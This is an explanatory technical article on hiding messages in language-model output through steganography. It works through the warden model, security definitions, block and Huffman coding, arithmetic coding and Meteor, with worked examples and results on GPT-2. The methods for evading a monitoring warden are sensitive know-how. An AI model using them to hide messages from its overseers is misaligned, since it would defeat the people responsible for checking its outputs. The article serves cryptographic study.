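# Hiding messages in language model text: arithmetic coding, Meteor and minimum-entropy coupling

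## What does it mean to hide a message in sampled text?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object, such as a picture, a sound recording or a piece of writing, so that an outsider who examines it does not suspect a message is there. Text was long an awkward choice because the sender hid the message by altering an existing text, for instance by replacing words with synonyms. Yan, Chu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) that such edits can hide few bits and leave traces that statistical tests can detect.

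Generative text steganography hides a message in newly generated text instead of altering an existing one. The sender runs a language model, a program that continues a text one token at a time (a token is often a word or part of a word). Ordinarily, the program uses a random number to pick each token. The sender uses the message in place of these random numbers, and a receiver who has the same model and a shared secret key can recover the message from the text.

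### The prisoners' problem

The standard setting is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. In the version in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), two inmates want to plan an escape, and the warden monitors the only channel between them. If the warden finds any encrypted message or code, both inmates go into solitary confinement. One inmate is the sender and the other is the receiver. A letter with nothing hidden in it is a covertext, and a letter with a hidden message is a stegotext. The warden wins if he can tell stegotext from covertext, even if he can't read the hidden message.

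Encryption alone would not help the inmates, because it hides what a message says but not the fact that someone is sending secrets. *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem under censorship. It reports that China's national firewall detects and blocks encryption-based tools such as Tor.

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) gives a small example that separates the goal of keeping a message secret from the goal of hiding that it exists. Suppose every innocent letter is a random string of bits with an even number of ones. The sender encrypts a one-bit message with a random one-bit key, writes the result in the first position, and adjusts the last bit so that the number of ones is odd. This changes at most two bits of the letter and reveals nothing about what the message says, but a warden who counts the ones will always catch the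 sender.

Cachin assumes, as is usual in cryptography, that the warden knows everything about the system except the key, so the inmates cannot rely on keeping their method secret.

### Sampling as a lookup in an interval

At each step, a language model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. To choose a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number *r* uniformly from the interval, outputs the token whose segment contains *r*, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

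A real model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. Four are enough to follow the arithmetic, and the same four will serve throughout:

| Token | Probability | Interval for *r* | Leading binary digits that all of the interval shares | log₂(1/probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 0 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 to 0.75 | none | 1.74 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 11 | 2.74 |
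| D | 0.10 | 0.90 to 1 | 111 | 3.32 |

If *r* is 0.62, the software outputs B. To hide a message, the sender builds *r* from the message bits instead of drawing it at random. The bits 0110, read as a binary fraction, give 0.375, which falls in A's interval, so the software outputs A. The receiver runs the same model on the same preceding text and gets the same four intervals. Seeing an A, the receiver knows that *r* was below 0.45. Every number in that interval has 0 as its first binary digit, so the first message bit must be 0.

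Kaptchuk and colleagues' scheme starts from this inference, but the inference does not always yield a bit. B's interval straddles one half, so a receiver who sees B cannot determine any bit of *r* with certainty, despite having ruled out 70% of its possible values. Much of the difference between coders is in what they do with this partial information.

The lookup requires both sides to know the probabilities, which was the obstacle for decades. Ding, Chen and colleagues observe in *Discop* that provably secure steganography stayed out of the mainstream because it needs a perfect sampler and an explicit distribution, and ordinary data provide neither. No one can write down the probability of the next word in a person's letter, but a generative model outputs its probabilities directly.

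### How much one token can carry

A token of probability *p* narrows the range of *r* to a fraction *p* of what it was, and that is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. An A is worth 1.15 bits and a D is worth 3.32, but D turns up only one time in ten. Weighting each value by its probability gives the entropy of the distribution:

$$H = 0.45(1.15) + 0.30(1.74) + 0.15(2.74) + 0.10(3.32) \approx 1.78 \text{ bits}$$

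Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about the token before seeing it. The token is the receiver's only evidence at that step, so on average the receiver can't learn more from it than that uncertainty. The most a token can carry on average is therefore 1.78 bits, although a step that happens to produce D may carry more. A 16-bit message would need about nine such tokens.

The ceiling holds only while the tokens keep their probabilities. A sender could hide two bits in each token by assigning 00 to A, 01 to B, 10 to C and 11 to D. But D would then appear in a quarter of the positions instead of a tenth, and a warden with the same model could detect this by counting. In *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) derive the corresponding bound for whole texts. If stegotext must follow the model's own distribution,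 the average number of message bits in a text cannot exceed the entropy of the model's distribution over finished, visible texts.

Efficiency can be measured in bits per token or as utilization. Bits per token is the number of message bits carried divided by the number of tokens generated; Feng and colleagues divide the expected number of bits by the expected number of tokens. Utilization is bits per token divided by the model's average entropy per token. A scheme that carried 1.5 bits per token on the four-token distribution would have a utilization of 84%.

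The second measure exists because the first depends heavily on the model and the text. Kaptchuk and colleagues plotted the entropy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as it generated text. They found that the entropy varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes fell close to zero. A step with only one possible token can't hide any information, and they note that after "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next token is almost certain to be "Rex".

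In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) measured an average of 5.86 bits of entropy per token when they sampled normally from GPT-2's whole vocabulary. At that rate, a 128-bit message takes at least about 22 tokens, or a sentence or two. The limit would be different for another model, or for the same model restricted to its most likely tokens, so a raw count of hidden bits per token depends on both the coder's efficiency and the model's entropy.

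### Two definitions of security

Cachin's model, which he first presented in 1998, treats the warden as a statistician with two hypotheses. Either the letter came from the covertext distribution $P_C$ or it came from the stegotext distribution $P_S$. Cachin measures the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible texts *x*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A scheme is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call perfect security the steganographic counterpart of Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy in cryptography. Under perfect security, no test can help the warden, however much computing power the warden has, because the two distributions are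 identical.

Cachin shows that if the divergence is $\varepsilon$ bits, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss a stegotext with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$. For the reckless sender with two bits per token, the divergence is 2 − 1.78, or about 0.22 bits per token, so such a warden would miss a one-token stegotext at least 86% of the time. Divergence accumulates over longer texts, however. If the sender keeps using the same distribution and the warden tolerates some fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's chance of missing the stegotext eventually halves every four or five tokens.

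For the same reason a small divergence per token is weak comfort in a long text. Wang and Moulin object to a version of Cachin's definition that divides the divergence by the length of the text and asks only that the quotient shrink to zero. The total can go on growing all the while, and then the warden's error probability tends to zero for a scheme with the label "perfectly secure". (Published figures also need some care, because Feng and colleagues put the stegotext distribution first in the formula. The order makes no difference at zero, but it does elsewhere.)

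Hopper, Langford and von Ahn found the information-theoretic definition too restrictive and replaced the all-powerful warden with an efficient one. Their definition takes the form of a game, the chosen-hiddentext attack. The warden may first draw as many samples of ordinary covertext as it likes. It then gets access to a second source, which is one of two things. It may be the real encoder, with a secret key inside, which hides any message the warden submits. Or it may be a decoy that ignores the message and returns ordinary covertext of the same length. The warden chooses the messages and the preceding history, studies what comes back, and outputs 1 or 0 as its verdict. Its advantage is

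$$\mathrm{Adv}(W) = \bigl|\Pr[W = 1 \text{ with the encoder}] - \Pr[W = 1 \text{ with the decoy}]\bigr|$$

An advantage of 0 means the warden does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. A scheme is computationally secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every higher power of 1/*n* as the key length *n* grows. The game is deliberately strict, since even a warden who chose the hidden message must be unable to tell whether the letter contains it.

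By the standards of cryptography, the sender gives up little by accepting this weaker definition. Hopper and colleagues prove that secure steganography in their sense is possible if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Ordinary encryption with short keys rests on the same assumption.

### Why the sender encrypts first

The lookup needs a random number, but messages are not random. In plain English stored as ASCII, every eight-bit character begins with a 0. A sender who fed those bits straight into the sampler would get an *r* below 0.5 whenever its first bit was the start of a new character. In those cases, if the remaining bits were random, the software would output A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time, and never C or D. Kaptchuk and colleagues also object that a warden with the same model could run the receiver's procedure and read the message.

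Encryption solves both problems, provided that the ciphertext (the encrypted message) looks like uniformly random bits. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest method. The sender writes the message in binary and flips each bit where the key has a 1. The receiver flips the same bits back to recover the message. If the key bits are fair coin flips and the sender uses them only once, the ciphertext is uniform whatever the message was. The paper also starts from uniform ciphertext in its theorem that perfect security amounts to a coupling, a joint distribution of ciphertext and covertext that preserves the distribution of each.

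A key as long as the message is inconvenient to share, so practical schemes stretch a short key with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. In *SparSamp* (2025), for example, stegotext and covertext differ only in the number the sampler uses at each step, which is derived from the message in stegotext and random in covertext. Anyone can run the sampler on a given number, so an efficient test that distinguished the two kinds of text could also distinguish the message-derived numbers from random ones. By assumption, no such test exists. This argument requires fresh randomness for every token, so a coder that reuses bits from one token to the next can be insecure even if the encryption is sound.

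A short-key scheme is therefore computationally secure at best, even if its reported KL divergence is zero. That zero usually refers only to the sampling step, which preserves the model's probabilities when its input is truly uniform. Feng and colleagues call the combined guarantee "computational zero-KL security".

### What most schemes take for granted

All of these proofs compare stegotext with text that somebody sampled normally from the model. They do not compare it with human writing. Yan and Murawaki make the gap explicit with an inequality, in which *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

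$$d(\text{real channel},\ \text{stegotext}) \le d(\text{real channel},\ \text{model}) + d(\text{model},\ \text{stegotext})$$

A steganographic scheme can shrink only the last term. If people on the channel do not normally send model output, even a perfect coder may give the sender away. Cachin gives an extreme example. Where the covertext is random bits, a string of encrypted bits is perfectly secure stegotext, but "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" Kaptchuk and colleagues reply that models keep getting better at imitating people, and that machine-written text is already normal in some places, such as news articles. The second reply seems stronger because it removes the first term, while the first reply relies on that term shrinking as models improve.

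Most schemes also assume that sender and receiver run the same model on the same prompt. The model need not be secret, and Kaptchuk and colleagues assume the censor has it too. But the receiver needs full access to the model's probabilities to reproduce the sender's intervals, and commercial models often don't provide it. Yan and colleagues report a recent shift towards schemes that need less access. In *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), for instance, both sides share a key, the history and a model interface that accepts a seed for its random numbers. The sender queries the model several times and sends whichever sample corresponds to the message.

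The warden in these definitions is passive and only reads the text. An active warden may also change the text, and can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Hopper and colleagues note that postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random for this purpose.

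## How does arithmetic coding turn a message into text?

The easiest way to let a message pick tokens is to label the tokens with bits in advance. In *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs*, Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki (2017) did this with an LSTM, a kind of neural network that was then the standard language model. They split the vocabulary at random into 2, 4 or 8 bins of equal size and labeled each bin with a different string of one, two or three bits. The split is the secret key. To hide the next block of bits, the sender finds the bin with that label and writes the LSTM's most likely token from it. The receiver recovers the bits by looking up the label of each token's bin.

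Encrypted bits are uniform, so this method, known as block coding, uses every bin equally often, but the model's probabilities rarely divide so evenly. In the four-token example, a random split might put A and B in one bin and C and D in the other. The first bin then has 75% of the model's probability, but block coding uses it only 50% of the time. With two bits per token, each token has its own bin, and block coding is the same as the earlier scheme that put D in a quarter of the positions.

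Fang and colleagues measured the damage in the tweets they generated using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model would be choosing among at each step. It rose from 135 with no message to 191, 381 and 833 at one, two and three bits per word. Adding the ten most common tokens to every bin, where they carried no bits, lowered the last figure to 477 but cut the rate from 3 bits per word to 1.53.

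Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, worked out the divergence for a gentler version, in which the sender draws from the chosen bin according to the model's probabilities. For blocks of *k* bits it is

$$D = k - H(B)$$

where *H(B)* is the entropy of the bin that ordinary sampling would hit. The split of A and B against C and D costs 1 − 0.81, or 0.19 bits per token. Pairing A with D and B with C would cost only 0.007, but the key fixes the split before anyone knows the probabilities, and these change at every step. With eight bins on the smallest GPT-2, Dai and Cai measured an average of 0.7 bits per token over 2,000 steps, with a cluster of steps near the maximum of 3.

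### Huffman coding

*RNN-Stega* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses a Huffman code, which gives short labels to likely tokens and long labels to unlikely ones. At each step the sender builds the code by repeatedly joining the two least likely tokens or groups of tokens. In the example, the sender joins C and D, then joins that pair to B, then joins the result to A, which gives the labels 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The sender reads message bits until they complete a label and writes the corresponding token, so 101100 becomes B, C, A.

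A label of *n* bits has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the tokens appear with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 instead of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The divergence is about 0.018 bits per token, or about 9 bits over 500 tokens. At 9 bits, Cachin's bound guarantees only that a warden who never accuses an innocent sender misses at least about one stegotext in 500.

The example also makes Huffman coding look better than it usually is, because its probabilities are close to powers of two. In a case from Dai and Cai, GPT-2 makes "of" overwhelmingly likely after the phrase "It is on top". No Huffman label is shorter than one bit, so the sender would write "of" only half the time. Such a step adds nearly one bit of divergence. Across the same 2,000 steps, the divergence averaged 0.12 bits per step, with a second cluster near 1 bit.

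Dai and Cai's remedy, patient-Huffman, compares the two distributions before each token. If they differ by more than a threshold, the sender samples normally and hides nothing in that token. The receiver can run the same comparison and skip the same tokens. Dai and Cai concede that the threshold must be tiny to bound the total difference over a long text, and that the method then depends on many next-token distributions having probabilities arbitrarily close to powers of two, which nobody has shown for fluent text.

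### Compression run backwards

Huffman coding is a data compression method that can be used for steganography by running it in reverse. A compressor turns text into a shorter string of bits. If it compresses well, the bits look random, since any remaining pattern would allow further compression. Feeding random bits to the decompressor therefore produces symbols with about the right frequencies. The sender decompresses the encrypted message into a stegotext, and the receiver compresses the stegotext to recover the encrypted message.

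The idea is older than neural language models. Norman Hardy (1994), in a mailing-list reply headed "standard for steganography?", proposed running a Huffman decoder on encrypted bits to imitate slightly biased data. He noted that Huffman coding can only produce probabilities that are powers of two, a flaw that "would show up without too much data". He suggested arithmetic coding instead, which avoids this restriction but is "tricky to program".

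Ding and colleagues credit the first steganographic construction based on arithmetic coding to Tri Van Le, who described it in *Efficient Provably Secure Public Key Steganography* (2003) as essentially optimal and free of decoding errors. Von Ahn and Hopper objected in *Public-Key Steganography* that decoding is error-free only if sender and receiver both know the exact distribution of the covertext, and that the construction fails on many natural channels. This objection was serious for letters or photographs, but a shared language model removes it, at least in theory.

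Researchers then applied arithmetic coding to generated images and speech, and *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) applied it to large language models. The paper cites a 2004 result by Sallee that arithmetic coding is optimal for steganography as well as for compression.

### A worked example

In arithmetic coding, the sender reads the whole encrypted message as one binary fraction rather than giving each token its own label. The sender keeps a single interval, which shrinks with every token.

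Suppose the message begins 10110000. Read as a binary fraction, this is 0.6875, and any later bits add less than 0.004. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divided among the four tokens as before. The fraction falls in B's segment, 0.45 to 0.75, so the first token is B.

The sender keeps only that segment and divides it in proportion to the next set of probabilities. A real model would compute new probabilities given that the text so far is B, but this example reuses the same four. A gets 0.45 to 0.585, B gets 0.585 to 0.675, C gets 0.675 to 0.72 and D gets 0.72 to 0.75. The fraction 0.6875 lies in C's segment, so the second token is C. The third division gives A the first 45% of C's segment, from 0.675 to 0.69525. The fraction lies in that range, so the third token is A.

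The fourth token depends on the bits after 10110000. If they are 11, the fraction is at least 0.6904 and the token is C.

| Token | Interval after it | Width | log₂(1/width) | Binary digits that both ends share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.74 | none |
| C | 0.675 to 0.72 | 0.045 | 4.47 | 101 |
| A | 0.675 to 0.69525 | 0.02025 | 5.63 | 101 |
| C | 0.69019 to 0.69323 | 0.00304 | 8.36 | 1011000 |

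To decode, the receiver runs the model on the same text and narrows the interval in the same way, but uses the received tokens instead of the message to choose each step. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (Shen, Ji and Han, 2020) describes the output as the binary digits shared by the two ends of the final interval. Every number between the ends also has those digits, so they must be message bits.

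After B, C and A, the interval represents about 5.6 bits of information, but the receiver can be sure of only three bits. The ends of the interval are 0.101011… and 0.101100…, which first differ at the fourth digit. The boundary is 0.6875 itself. Numbers in the interval below it have 0 as the fourth digit, and the rest have 1. The narrow interval preserves the other 2.6 bits of information for use with later tokens. When the fourth token turns out to be C, the whole interval lies above the boundary and the receiver learns four more digits at once. Arithmetic coding can therefore use the partial information in a token like B, which on its own reveals no bit with certainty.

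Encoding stops when the tokens determine the whole message. The receiver has to know where the message ends, since the shared digits may run past its last bit. Ziegler and colleagues handle this with an end token that both sides agree on beforehand.

### Why the text follows the model

Each division multiplies the interval's width by the probability of the chosen token. After B, C and A the width is 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.02025, which is the probability that ordinary sampling produces these three tokens. A fraction drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 lands in an interval with probability equal to the interval's width, so it selects each text with the same probability as ordinary sampling.

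A real message is only approximately such a fraction. A message of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values, which are evenly spaced and, after encryption, equally likely. With four bits, the approximation is poor. Eight of the sixteen values lead to A as the first token, four to B, three to C and one to D, giving probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.0625. But the share of values in an interval differs from the interval's width by less than 2⁻ᴸ, so with 16 bits the error in any token's probability is below 0.00002.

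Ding and colleagues consider this inadequate. They argue that the distortion vanishes only for infinitely long messages, and that it shrinks with the length of the message, whereas computational security requires it to shrink with the length of the key. Huang, Just and colleagues (2024), in *OD-Stega*, call the mismatch negligible for a reasonably long sequence. Both can be right, because the error matters mainly near the end of the message. Once the interval has room for only one possible message, the remaining tokens are no longer random. If the sender appends random bits for as long as the text continues, the fraction never runs out of digits and this source of distortion disappears, but the receiver then needs a way to tell the message from the padding. Padding does not fix two other problems that Ding and colleagues raise, the reuse of randomness from one token to the next and the rounding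 of probabilities in real code.

The interval widths also determine capacity, because on average a text narrows the message down by as many bits as the model's entropy. Typically a couple of those bits are still unsettled when the text ends, and that number does not grow with the text's length. For 100 tokens from the example distribution, which have about 178 bits of entropy, the loss is about 1%. Huffman coding on the same distribution carries 1.75 bits per token against an entropy of 1.78, so arithmetic coding adds little capacity here, and its main advantage is that it matches the model's probabilities more closely.

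### Tests on GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave the model the first three sentences of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and generated one more sentence for each from random message bits. For comparison, they reimplemented block and Huffman coding on the same model. Arithmetic coding had the lowest divergence of the three between 1 and 5 bits per word. With GPT-2's probabilities left unmodified, its divergence was 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), close to the theoretical value of zero.

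Most of their runs did modify the probabilities, using two controls that are also common in ordinary text generation. The first is temperature. A temperature of τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. At τ = 0.4, the lowest setting they used, the example's A would rise from 45% to 69% and D would fall from 10% to under 2%. The entropy would drop from 1.78 bits to 1.16, and the divergence from the original distribution would be about 0.33 bits per token, far worse than Huffman's 0.018. Raising the temperature increases capacity. Huang and colleagues proved that, for a given KL divergence, this is the change that yields the most entropy.

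The second control is top-*k* truncation, which keeps only the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues kept 300 out of about 50,000. Shen and colleagues show that each truncated step costs

$$D = -\log_2 Z_K$$

where $Z_K$ is the combined probability of the tokens that remain. Dropping D from the example leaves 0.90 and costs 0.15 bits. (Both papers put the stegotext distribution first in the divergence. In Cachin's order the result would be infinite, because ordinary samples sometimes contain a token that truncated text never does.)

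Shen and colleagues give three reasons to truncate anyway: rare tokens make the text less fluent, very small segments exhaust the computer's precision, and a large vocabulary slows the coder down. The first problem comes from GPT-2, since ordinary sampling would produce the rare tokens just as often. At each step, their coder sets *K* to the smallest number of tokens whose combined probability reaches 2⁻ᵟ, so no step loses more than δ bits to truncation. With δ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.87, and the coder would keep A, B and C in the example.

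In one generated sentence, 10 tokens were enough after "Following the retreat", where "of" came next, while the step after "Following the retreat of the" needed 1,059. Most steps needed fewer than 50, so a fixed limit of 300 wastes effort at those steps and still cuts too much at others. On their news messages, with the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 throughout, the coders compared as follows:

| Coder and setting | Bits per token | Divergence (bits) |
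|---|---|---|
| Block, 8 bins | 3.00 | 2.68 |
| Huffman, 128 most likely tokens | 4.20 | 0.43 |
| Patient-Huffman, threshold 0.8 | 1.83 | 0.27 |
| Arithmetic, 900 most likely tokens | 4.36 | 0.15 |
| Self-adjusting arithmetic, δ = 0.01 | 4.78 | 0.12 |

If truncation can account for at most 0.01 bits at any step, most of the 0.12-bit average in the last row must come from something else. Rounding in the 26-bit arithmetic is one possible cause.

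With a fixed δ, the total can also grow with the text, so 500 tokens at 0.01 bits each could add up to 5 bits. Shen and colleagues can bound the total by shrinking the allowance to δ₀/*t*² at token *t*, because that series has a finite sum. With δ₀ = 0.01, the total variation distance between stegotext and model output stays below 0.08 however long the text is. By the hundredth token, however, the allowance is a millionth of a bit, so the coder must keep nearly the whole vocabulary and loses the speed and tidier prose that truncation was meant to provide.

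### Why the closest match did not fool people

Ziegler and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read the start of an article and judge whether the sentence that followed was a likely continuation, considering its sense, grammar and factual accuracy. The workers accepted more than half of the sentences from both Huffman and arithmetic coding at rates up to 3 bits per word. The ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of the real next sentences only at 1 bit per word. Arithmetic coding produced that rate at a temperature of 0.4, whereas its divergence was lowest at a temperature of 1, which gave about 4 bits per word.

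The divergence compares stegotext with GPT-2's output, while the raters compared it with a news article. Stegotext that closely matches GPT-2's output also has its mistakes, including the occasional unlikely word. One article described a body painter who recruits members of the public, and the stegotext continued that the volunteers were "drugged and disoriented after their arrival". The continuation is grammatical, but few readers would take it for the next line of the story. A lower temperature removes many such choices, so the text seems more natural to a person who sees one sentence, but a warden with the model and many samples could notice that likely words appear too often. Lowering the temperature also reduces the entropy, which is why the convincing text carried so few bits.

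Raters who rejected stegotext that closely matched GPT-2's output were in effect rejecting GPT-2's own prose. Dai and Cai use an inequality to separate the coder's error from the model's. In those terms, the coder had almost eliminated the distance between the model and the stegotext, and the raters noticed the distance between the model and real writing. Ziegler and colleagues expected better models to close that second gap without any change to the coder. Their rate of 1 bit per word reflects GPT-2 in 2019 and is not a limit of arithmetic coding.

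The ratings are an imprecise measure. When Shen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 articles, raters accepted 51% of the sentences from the self-adjusting coder and only 67% of the genuine ones. Most of the rejected stegotexts contained factual errors.

### Compressing the message first

The message is often text itself, and storing it at eight bits per character is wasteful, so Ziegler and colleagues first compress it with the same coder. The sender runs the receiver's procedure on the message with no preceding text, which produces nearly uniform bits. The sender then turns those bits into a stegotext that continues a news article. The receiver recovers the bits using the article as context, then expands them into the message with no preceding text.

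Because the same model compresses the message and generates the stegotext, Ziegler and colleagues expect the two to be of comparable length. But Shen and colleagues' news sentences averaged 14.3 words and compressed to 211 bits, which would need about 44 tokens of stegotext at 4.78 bits per token. A short message with no context is probably harder to predict than the continuation of an article, so each of its words takes more bits to encode than a word of stegotext can carry.

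The sender still has to encrypt the compressed bits before hiding them, because the warden may well have the same language model if it is a public one like GPT-2. Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe the conversion into bits as essentially the encryption step, and Ziegler and colleagues count the language model as part of the key.

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, make the stegotext exactly as long as the message by using token ranks instead of bits. The sender records the rank of each message token among the model's predictions (first, third and so on), then writes the stegotext under a secret prompt, choosing the token with the same rank at each step.

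However, ranks do not preserve probabilities. Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability above 95% after "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius". In a magazine article that Norelli and Bronstein analysed, the first-ranked token appeared only about 40% of the time. A stegotext that uses the ranks of such an article would often contain something other than "Caesar" at that point, much as a Huffman coder often fails to produce "of" after "It is on top".

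## What does Meteor add to arithmetic coding?

Ziegler and colleagues measured how closely the output of arithmetic coding follows GPT-2's distribution, but did not prove that their coder withstands the chosen-hiddentext attack. Cryptographers had been publishing schemes with such proofs since 2002. Kaptchuk and colleagues tried one of these on GPT-2, found it unusable, and designed Meteor to be provably secure while keeping the stegotext to a practical length.

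### Resampling until a token fits

The older schemes use rejection sampling. Sender and receiver share a function that labels every token 0 or 1. To send a 1, the sender draws tokens from the channel until one is labeled 1, then sends that token. The receiver applies the function to the token to recover the bit. The sender doesn't need to know the tokens' probabilities, which made the method attractive when the channel was a person's letters or photographs. If the tokens with each label have a total probability of exactly one half and the message bits are uniform, every token keeps its usual frequency.

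This method fails when the next word is predictable. Suppose "Rex" has a probability of 99%, and the only alternative has a probability of 1% and carries the opposite label. When the message requires the alternative, a sender who gives up after a few draws will usually write "Rex" anyway, and the receiver will get a wrong bit with no sign of an error. A sender who allows 128 redraws will find the alternative 73% of the time, but it will then appear in about 36% of such places instead of 1%.

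Hopper and colleagues avoid the distortion by allowing a single redraw. Their keyed function relabels the tokens at every position, so the sender keeps the first draw half the time, whatever it is, and otherwise replaces it with another draw from the same distribution. The label matches the message bit with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac14 \Pr[\text{the two draws differ}]$$

In the four-token example, two draws differ 67.5% of the time, so the receiver gets the right bit 67% of the time. To make decoding more reliable, the sender repeats each bit over many tokens and the receiver takes a majority vote. When only one token is possible, it has a 50% chance of matching the bit, so Hopper and colleagues' proof that decoding works assumes that every stretch of text of a certain length has a minimum amount of entropy.

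Their block scheme also needs many draws to pack several bits into one, about 2ʷ for *w* bits. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that the number of draws must grow at this exponential rate if the sender knows nothing about the channel beyond its entropy and can only sample from it. They concluded that any significant improvement must come from assumptions about the channel. Arithmetic coding and Meteor both assume that sender and receiver know the model's probabilities.

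Kaptchuk and colleagues tested a public-key version that sends one bit per token and limits the number of redraws to *k*. It failed every time they used it to hide a 16-byte message in GPT-2 text. In the first of two repairs they tried, both sides skip every step whose entropy is below a threshold, such as 4.5 bits. The failure rate fell to between 0 and 10%, but the sender chose tokens in some probability ranges far too often, and a warden with access to the model could notice this.

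The second repair has a security proof. The sender draws tokens in groups, each long enough to reach a set amount of entropy, and hides one bit in each group. With 16 bits of entropy per group and *k* = 16, the 16-byte message took 503 tokens and 43 seconds on a desktop graphics processor (GPU), and the text was 149 times as long as the message. With both settings at 128, it took 2,995 tokens and nearly 13 minutes, and the text was 871 times as long.

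The shorter text is hardly practical, because Kaptchuk and colleagues say that *k* should be about twice the security parameter. That would make the parameter 8 in the first case and 64 in the second.

### One step of Meteor

Meteor returns to the lookup in an interval, so it needs only one draw per token. Sender and receiver share the key of a pseudorandom generator, and the sender repeats five steps:

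1. Take the next 32 bits of the message, starting with the first one not yet sent.
2. Take 32 new bits from the generator (the mask) and flip each message bit where the mask has a 1.
3. Read the result as a binary fraction *r* and output the token whose interval contains *r*.
4. Count the leading binary digits that all numbers in that interval share, and move forward in the message by that many bits.
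5. Throw away the mask, compute the next distribution and start again.

The receiver finds the token's interval, reads the shared digits, and flips them back using the start of the same mask. The mask also encrypts the message, so the sender does not have to encrypt it first. The sender does not have to tell the receiver how many bits each token carries, because both can compute that from the interval.

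Suppose the message begins 0110100111. With the four-token distribution at every step, and masks of 8 bits instead of 32 for legibility, the first three tokens might be these:

| Message bits | Mask | Result | As a fraction | Token | Shared digits | Bits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101001 | 11011010 | 10110011 | 0.699 | B | none | none |
| 01101001 | 10100110 | 11001111 | 0.809 | C | 11 | 01 |
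| 10100111 | 10010101 | 00110010 | 0.195 | A | 0 | 1 |

B's interval straddles one half, so B carries no message bits and the sender tries the same eight bits again under a new mask. All numbers in C's interval begin with 11, and the second mask begins with 10, so the receiver recovers 01.

An A always sends one bit in this example, a B none, a C two and a D three. Weighted by their probabilities, that comes to

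$$0.45(1) + 0.30(0) + 0.15(2) + 0.10(3) = 1.05 \text{ bits per token}$$

or 59% of the available 1.78. The position of an interval matters as well as its width. In an illustration from Kaptchuk and colleagues, the model gives "The" a probability of 17% and "A" 12%. "The" sends two bits, but the rarer "A" sends none because its interval crosses one half.

Arithmetic coding also settled three bits with B, C and A, but it carried another 2.6 bits forward, so the next C settled four more. In Meteor that C would send only two bits, because Meteor loses whatever a token reveals beyond the shared digits. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) calls Meteor the first practical provably secure scheme for language models, but says it does not fully use the model's entropy.

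### Why each token needs a new mask

Kaptchuk and colleagues introduce the mask to prevent what they call reuse of randomness. Suppose the sender encrypted the message once at the start, then used the next unsent bits, *r*, to choose each token without masking them again. If *r* fell in B's interval, the sender would transmit no bits and *r* would stay the same. The sender would then keep choosing B for as long as the distribution stayed the same.

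A real model would produce different probabilities after B, so the text would probably move on to other tokens. The warden would still know that *r* lies between 0.45 and 0.75, and could rule out any next token whose interval lies entirely outside that range. Kaptchuk and colleagues describe a milder case, where 90% of the values in the interval begin with 0. A warden could then predict the first digit of the next *r* with 90% confidence, and would detect the bias over enough trials.

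Without a new mask, tokens that send bits would leak as well. After an A, *r* is between 0 and 0.45. The sender drops the first digit, which doubles the fraction, so the next *r* is between 0 and 0.90 and can never pick D. In ordinary text from this distribution, D follows one A in ten. A warden who knows the model could catch the sender by noticing that D never follows A, even though the encryption is sound. A new mask at every token makes each *r* uniform again, regardless of the earlier tokens.

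### Whether arithmetic coding has the same flaw

Kaptchuk and colleagues say arithmetic coding is insecure for the same reason. Others have since repeated this claim, including Bai, Pang and colleagues in *Shimmer* (2025) and Yan and Murawaki. *SparSamp* rejects the claim on the grounds that arithmetic coding updates the intervals after each token, but does not develop the argument.

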